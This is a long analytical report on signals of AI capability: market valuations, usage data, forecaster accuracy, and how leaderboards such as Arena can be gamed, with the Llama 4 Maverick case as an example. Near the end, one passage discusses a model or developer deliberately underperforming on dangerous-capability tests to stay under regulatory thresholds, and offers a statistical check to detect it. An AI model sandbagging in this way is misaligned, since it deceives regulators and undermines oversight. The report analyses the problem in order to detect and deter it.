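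| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database and news | Nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal analytics | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal analytics | About 13% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment data | 9% |

These falls were far larger than that day's 1.43% decline in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Investors blamed the plug-ins, but they had been worrying about AI competition for months. Thomson Reuters shares had already lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX shares were falling towards half their peak of the previous February.

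Anthropic had described the plug-ins as a relatively minor update, according to Fortune (2026). They came out six days before its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they packaged abilities an existing model already had. When Opus 4.6 arrived, FactSet's shares fell another 10%. The add-ons and one of the best models in the world had therefore moved the share price by about the same amount. The plug-ins made it easier for investors to see which companies a capable model might replace, which benchmark scores published months earlier had not done.

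The investors may also have misjudged the threat. According to Law Gazette, Anthropic announced on 24 February that Cowork would connect directly to LegalZoom, Salesforce and DocuSign products, and Thomson Reuters' chief executive joined a customer panel at the event. If AI agents need a legal database to work from, a better agent could bring the database's owner more business. The fall on 3 February is good evidence that investors feared AI competition, but weak evidence of how well Claude could do a lawyer's work.

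### What goes into a valuation

A developer's value depends on its models' capability, but also on demand, costs, competitors and the law. Suppose a company sells a billion units of AI work at $10 each, and each costs $6 to produce, for a profit of $4 billion. It releases a better model and sales double. A rival then matches the model, and the company has to cut its price to $7. Revenue rises to $14 billion but costs rise to $12 billion, so profit halves. The share price would probably fall even though capability and usage have both increased.

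Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. The company was not yet publicly listed, but traders could bet on its eventual value. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract on which the expected valuation fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance of a valuation of at least $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered only to 83%.

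Claude could do the same things on all of those days. The prices reflected guesses about how courts would rule, how many customers would leave and how much the publicity would help. Anyone who measured capability by the valuation would have recorded a 14% loss of capability and a full recovery in the same week.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reported a closing price of $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the close, whereas AP reported that its value passed $2 trillion at one point. If both used the same share count, $2 trillion would have required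 a price of about $149, far above the close. AP also reported that the shares kept much of their early gain, so the two reports probably counted shares differently, for example by including or excluding those promised to staff.

The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, losing all its gains for the year, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). METR reported rapid growth in time horizons the same day. Two weeks later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, lost more than 3% after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). Sales can be slow because a model is disappointing, but also because customers are short of money or a rival charges less.

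### Usage as revealed preference

Usage could be better evidence of a model's quality than Arena votes. A company loses money and time every month it pays for a poor model, while an Arena visitor loses nothing by voting for a wrong answer. Economists call a choice in which the chooser has something to lose a revealed preference, and they usually trust it more than a stated opinion.

The most detailed public usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models through one connection. It counts the tokens each model processes and updates the totals on its website daily. Developers can easily switch between models, so their choices provide some information about the models. Borri and colleagues report that the average account has used more than five models and that 70% of accounts have used at least two providers.

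Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens and warn that developers and other sophisticated users are probably overrepresented. Its data leave out most people who use ChatGPT on a phone or Claude through an employer's contract with Anthropic. OpenRouter's weekly token total grew nearly 1,400-fold, from 11.4 billion in January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, but that increase includes the platform's own growth.

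Token counts also measure the volume of text rather than the number of users or tasks. An agent that rereads a 50,000-token file at each of 20 steps processes a million tokens for one job, as many as a thousand chats of 1,000 tokens each. Borri and colleagues measure agent work by counting requests in which a model used an outside tool. Such requests grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to 52% by April 2026. A model popular with agent developers can therefore lead in tokens with relatively few users.

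Business-adoption data come closer to counting customers. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes a monthly index of the share of its business customers that pay for AI products, with separate figures for the main developers. The index is based on payments, so it doesn't rely on businesses to report their own use accurately. But Ramp's customers include many technology companies, and the index misses free accounts and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of businesses every two weeks, but it asks whether they use AI, so the results provide little information about any particular model.

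Several things can change these figures while the models stay the same:

- **Price cuts.** Research that Björkegren cites found that open models cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal capability, and that their share of one marketplace moved with relative prices as well as capability. If one model costs $10 per million tokens, another costs $1.50, and customers spend the same amount on each, the cheaper one will have 87% of the tokens.
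- **Free offers.** A developer that gives a model away for a month can raise its token count enormously, while an index of paying businesses such as Ramp's may show no change or even a fall.
- **Default settings.** Many people never change the model that a program selects for them. If 60% of a coding tool's users keep the default, switching it from one model to another moves 60% of that tool's users overnight, although none of them has compared the two.
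- **Publicity.** Claude rose from 120th on Apple's App Store in January 2026 to first after the Pentagon dispute, according to Astral Codex Ten.

A researcher can allow for some of this by looking at spending as well as tokens, and by separating long-standing customers from new ones. A rise in spending by long-standing customers, with no change in price or default, is much better evidence that a model has improved than a jump in its token share.

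### Usefulness and danger

Tests mostly measure whether a model can do a task once, under conditions the tester has chosen. Usage can show whether people find the model worth using over months of ordinary work, with the small delays and errors that benchmarks don't count. For example, agent work grew on OpenRouter, where customers were paying for models to carry out many steps in a row. This suggests that the results were often good enough to keep.

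Price differences can be informative in the same way. If a customer keeps paying several times more for a closed model than for an open one with the same benchmark scores, they probably have a reason that the benchmarks don't measure. That reason may be reliability, but it may also be customer support, data protection or the difficulty of switching.

Share prices and usage figures barely reflect dangerous capabilities. If 50 of a model's 50 million users tried to design a biological weapon with it, they would be one user in a million, and their success would not visibly change anyone's revenue. Safety measures can also reduce usage without reducing capability. When the US government's export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June 2026, its public usage fell to zero, but the model was as capable as before.

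A regulator who saw bond yields rise after a model's release couldn't tell whether investors expected human extinction or unlimited abundance, because either prospect would raise yields. People who expect to die soon, for example, have little reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi's model counts both extinction and abundance as extreme outcomes. They calculate that the average fall in yields could reflect a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome.

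## How well have forecasters anticipated AI capabilities?

Forecasters can warn of a capability before any model has it, whereas benchmarks, votes, share prices and usage figures all respond to existing models. Their record on AI is uneven. They have usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and several times they predicted that a capability was years away when a model already had it.

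### How panels and platforms combine judgements

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey, and the panel answers questions every month. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel's members are more than 330 computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, who predicted very accurately in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

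Each panellist gives a central estimate and a range for a quantity such as a future market share. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) explains that the institute fits a curve to each person's estimates and pools the curves. The headline figure is usually the median answer. If five people put the chance of an event at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 21%. Using the median prevents one extreme answer from distorting the result, but it doesn't show that two of the five people think the event quite likely.

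Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which publishes the median and the range of the middle half of the community's estimates. Forecasters don't have to stake money, unlike traders in the best-model markets. Surveys of AI researchers ask each person for three years and three matching probabilities for each milestone. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps depend on the analyst's judgement.

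### Forecasts as early warning

Forecasters can also estimate what a test result would mean before the test is run. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms). They then estimated it again, assuming hypothetical test results. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median estimate rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. A result showing that AI systems beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, would have given them little new information, because many already expected models to saturate it by 2027. A regulator could use such estimates to decide which tests to commission.

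*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also developer safeguards and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

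One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but when the researchers then ran the comparison, they found that a model had already done it. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

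The forecast was therefore wrong about current AI capabilities, and running the test was a better guide to them than asking the panel. The conditional estimate was still useful because it gave policymakers some idea of how much the result should worry them.

The same institute also asked forecasters how much language models would help people with practical laboratory work, and this time they overestimated. In a randomised trial, some participants could use language models and others only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did. The median forecast for how much the models would help was 27%, and the result was 5%. Superforecasters came closer than the specialists in virology and biosecurity.

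### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They worked in stages, and the rules rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Of the 172 questions, 38 have known answers so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

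| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, and anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four questions. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about one chance in 32,000 of all four results happening, but that calculation wrongly treats the results as independent.

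Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

Forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

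### Benchmark scores twelve months ahead

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the medians with the results:

| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
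| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

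The FrontierMath forecast's apparent accuracy is less impressive because many respondents had already seen a large part of the answer. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of about 24%, while it was open. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached by the end of 2024. Forecasts rose only after the announcement, so the 40% forecast combines answers from two groups with very different information.

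Other errors came partly from the survey materials. They listed 35% as the best Cybench score, although a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The revenue baseline dated from August 2024, whereas the year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. Correcting the baseline would not have been enough to make the revenue forecast accurate, because even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

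SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of its questions were faulty and doubted that these had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate, so some forecasters may have judged the models correctly but underestimated the benchmark's flaws.

These respondents were not typical of the wider profession. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their benchmark forecasts might therefore be better than the profession's.

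### Outcomes in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores LEAP forecasts, including those Todd made as a panellist. The table combines some of the LEAP forecasts with forecasts from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

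| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (median expert, late 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest task done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
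| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% (median expert, September 2025) | September 2026 |

Two of these forecasts were almost out of date when the surveys closed. The LiveCodeBench survey ended on 20 December 2025, nine days after the release of GPT-5.2, which soon scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had already solved three different problems between them, which makes the jump less dramatic. METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model came out three days before the time-horizon survey closed, so a developer already had much of the capability that panellists expected by December.

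The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people had solved only one in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution from any source is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert on the panel gave figures of 10% and 20% for AI, which implied that AI would do little to change the rate this decade.

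OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, followed in November. The quarter of expert panellists with the highest forecasts had given at least a 50% chance of such a result by 2030. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do so within a year and a half. OpenAI's solution came about 20 months after that statement. Other panellists dismissed such corporate claims or argued that the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current models could not make. Some gave low figures for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities, which was that the prize rules require at least two years of checking.

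In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years. By July 2026, several systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

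### Do the errors run in one direction?

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. One reason, according to Todd, is that steady gains in capability don't produce steady gains in percentage points. On the S-shaped curve that links capability to scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 18%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in percentage points gives 66% by mid-September 2026, while extending it along the curve gives about 87%, much nearer the actual 94%. However, the projection depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from o3's 24% in December 2024 would have given only about 54%.

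People who expected very rapid progress have sometimes overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI development published in 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the middle of that year. The actual best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Todd reports a later estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

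AI revenue has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, including those in that scenario, where the largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion a year at that time. Use at work also grew faster than most LEAP forecasters expected. They thought AI would assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they overestimated public concern and how much language models would help in the laboratory.

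Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 show a similar split within one person's judgement. In January, Cotra chose five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by December and five harder ones with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores these predictions as of mid-August. AI had done, or probably could do, three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, research worthy of a top mathematics journal, but was not close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. The total of four tasks, including the uncertain cases, was close to the five or so that the stated probabilities imply for the whole year, with over four months left.

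No single correction would fix all these errors. Doubling the 2025 revenue forecast would have made it almost exactly right, but doubling the laboratory forecast would have raised it to 54%, when the actual result was 5%.

### How quickly do forecasts change?

LEAP surveys its panel every month on different subjects, and first repeated a question in spring 2026, nine months after asking it. The question asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across all groups, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. METR's time horizons, doubling about every four months, would have grown nearly fivefold in the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because anyone who already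 expected that growth had no reason to change a forecast for 2040.

Surveys of AI researchers are less frequent, and their forecasts have not always moved closer to actual events. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That points to about 2050. Forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks were earlier than in the previous year. But when over 1,000 researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd. The samples differ, so the later date may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

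Forecasts moved in the same direction on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which asks about a Millennium Prize Problem. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, it was December 2035. The community's estimated chance of a solution before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 26.5%, even though AI had reached gold level at the Olympiad in between. Only 14 people had contributed to the earlier forecast and 17 to the later one, so a few forecasters joining or leaving could account for the change.

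The Navier–Stokes solution may not have moved forecasts much either. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The quotation doesn't identify the forecast. If the forecast required journal publication, part of the gap between the proof and 2035 would be publishing time.

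Individual specialists revise their forecasts faster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of new test results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When forecasters wait for METR's results, any delay in those results also delays their revisions.

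Forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. After GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of full automation of AI research before 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later described an update towards faster progress, because Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 had exceeded expectations. Like the survey respondents who raised their estimates after o3, these forecasters revised theirs only after the evidence was public.

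### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that many of these figures rest on few people, and that adding more helps less than one might think. Forecasters read the same news and can see one another's answers on an open platform, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

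effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) lists a similar Metaculus question, about when anyone would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, to which 61 people contributed forecasts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as three independent forecasters.

Forecasters can reply that combining answers clearly improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament. LEAP's experts also disagree too much for herding to be the only explanation. On the Millennium problems, the top quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. Still, a group's median can be much too low even when its members disagree widely.

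Badly worded questions are a more practical problem. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) objected that these are different quantities, since someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid. The institute accepted the point and revised its report.

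A precisely worded question can also exclude the kind of event it was meant to anticipate. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because the model had already been released.

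Many forecasts take years to check, so it is hard to know which forecasters to trust. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. The institute hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term views deserved more weight, but it found no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Yearly surveys give quicker feedback, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* repeats the 2025 exercise with new questions.

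Even accurate forecasts may go unused. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus says in Asterisk that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. Cost and delay may be part of the reason. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and argues that AI forecasters now remove much of that obstacle. A regulator could ask them the same question every day. However, their skill has been shown on ordinary questions, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. METR and the biological-risk study used conditional forecasts to work out what a future test result would mean.

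## Which signals can be manipulated, and by whom?

Most of the errors described so far were unintentional, such as faulty questions, small samples and bad guesses. But some people gain when a signal is wrong. Developers sell more if a model ranks first and may escape legal duties if it scores low. Traders profit when a ranking or price moves their way, and insiders profit from knowing the result early. Researchers have studied arena ratings in the most detail because large companies advertise them and anyone can vote.

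### Developers who want a high rank

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Public records leave out models tested under code names, so the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. This sample included 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Arena's separate vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found no private models from universities.

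Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few comparisons, and they disclosed this.

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains from luck, even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then:

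expected inflation = σ × E(N)

E(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, σ is about 11 rating points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
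|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In November 2026, 22 points would have lifted a model from around tenth place to near the top of Arena's text list.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger effects, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in one passage and about 100 from testing ten in another. By the formula above, the first figure needs a σ of 27 and the second a σ of 65. Voting error alone would reach 65 only if each variant had about 30 votes, so the 100-point figure depends on real differences between the variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,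 which is close to the 14 in the table.

LMArena (now Arena) also pointed out that the inflation fades as new votes come in. If the winning variant had 1,000 votes in testing and receives 9,000 more after release, a 22-point boost shrinks to about two points. The boost matters most in the first weeks, when newspapers report the rank and monthly contracts may settle on it.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who could keep only the higher score would still have benefited from that noise. The expected benefit from two copies is small, though, and the 17-point gap overstates it, because the higher score should be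 compared with the average of the two.

Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097. When variants really differ, choosing the one with the best score can give a lasting advantage. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The best measured score will be about 46 points above average. About 11 of those points are luck and will disappear, but the other 35 will remain because voters really do prefer that variant.

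LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is fair if the aim is to please people in chat, but weaker if a government treats the rating as a measure of capability, because the developer may have gained 35 points by finding the tone that visitors like.

### Unequal access to Arena's data

Developers can also learn from every comparison. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The shares were uneven partly because some developers tested more private variants and Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Another cause was that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although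 it officially listed only 47 as retired.

LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer could submit private variants. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of Arena's data, not 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from definitions, because Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

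Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data to see how much it could help. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for performance on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from models that weren't trained specifically to do well on Arena-style questions, and it might not hold for one that was. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to do well on such questions without becoming more capable in general, but it doesn't show how many rating points a developer would gain.

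### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena in April 2025, but visitors had voted on a different version from the one people could download. Meta's announcement had called the one on Arena an experimental chat version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked about 32nd.

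This is the clearest documented case of a developer's choices distorting a leading signal. The fall of about 30 places is far too large to be luck, so it shows how much a model's rank can depend on tuning for voters. Anyone who relied on the first rating would have badly misjudged the model that was actually available.

### Which criticisms still apply?

Arena has changed its policy since 2025, but it has not adopted three of the five main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*:

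| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted. The developer gets the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for comparison fairly | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
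| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena has partly addressed the luck problem. In 2025 it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. That September, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release. The label has a broader scope than the promise, but Arena removes it after "enough" fresh votes, a number the policy doesn't specify. A rule or contract that uses Arena ratings could ignore preliminary scores.

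Arena's written policy now closes the Maverick loophole. Under it, Arena requires the written confirmation described earlier and removes any model whose public version turns out to differ from the one visitors tried. In April 2026, Arena still let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The October version of the policy no longer mentions this.

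Developers can still select models to suit voters' taste, and their access to data is still unequal. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* capped the votes released to a developer at 20%. Arena now says only that it shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. It also guarantees that at least 20% of comparisons will be between public models, so as many as 80% could include an unreleased one. Developers with many variants can still collect more data than those with few, and outsiders can't see how many variants a developer tested before a score was published.

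Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. There is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better rating, and Arena has released its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work. A regulator would still want a firmer separation between the leaderboard and the paid service before basing legal duties on the rankings.

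Developers can also manipulate benchmark results by trying several test setups and advertising the best score, or by training on material that closely resembles the questions. Such training is harder to excuse than accidental contamination.

### Developers who want to stay under a line

When scoring above a threshold triggers duties, these incentives can reverse, and a model or its developer may deliberately underperform on the test. A developer could also get a lower rating by selecting among variants. If it could submit whichever of ten equally good variants had scored worst on Arena after 1,000 votes each, its expected rating would be about 17 points too low.

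Developers have little incentive to score low deliberately on tests that customers follow, because looking worse than a rival loses them sales. The incentive is stronger on tests that few customers care about, such as those for dangerous capabilities, which are the tests safety rules are most likely to use. Developers also run many of these tests themselves before outsiders have access to the model.

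Comparing signals can help expose a deliberately lowered score. The item-response formula described earlier predicts how a model should do on one benchmark from its results on others. If it predicts 50%, most results should fall between 39% and 61%, based on the typical error found in *The Price of Intelligence*. A result of 25% would be about two and a half typical errors too low. That wouldn't prove anyone had held the model back, since some models really are weak in one field, but it would justify a second test by someone else. The check fails if the developer keeps all of the model's scores low, or if too few outside results exist.

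### Traders who need a particular ranking

Polymarket contracts on the best AI model drew more than $200 million in fifteen months. They settled according to a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often only a few points apart, so a trader can profit from a small change in a model's rating even if the model itself has not changed.

The number of false votes needed to raise a model's rating depends on how many real votes it already has. If a model has 10,000 votes and wins half its comparisons, another 230 wins would raise its rating by about eight points, which was the largest gap between neighbours in Arena's top fifteen in November 2026. A model with 50,000 votes and the same win rate would need about 1,150 more wins. But voters can't choose which models appear. If 100 models appear equally often, each is in one of every 50 comparisons, so someone would have to go through about 11,500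 comparisons to cast 230 votes for one model.

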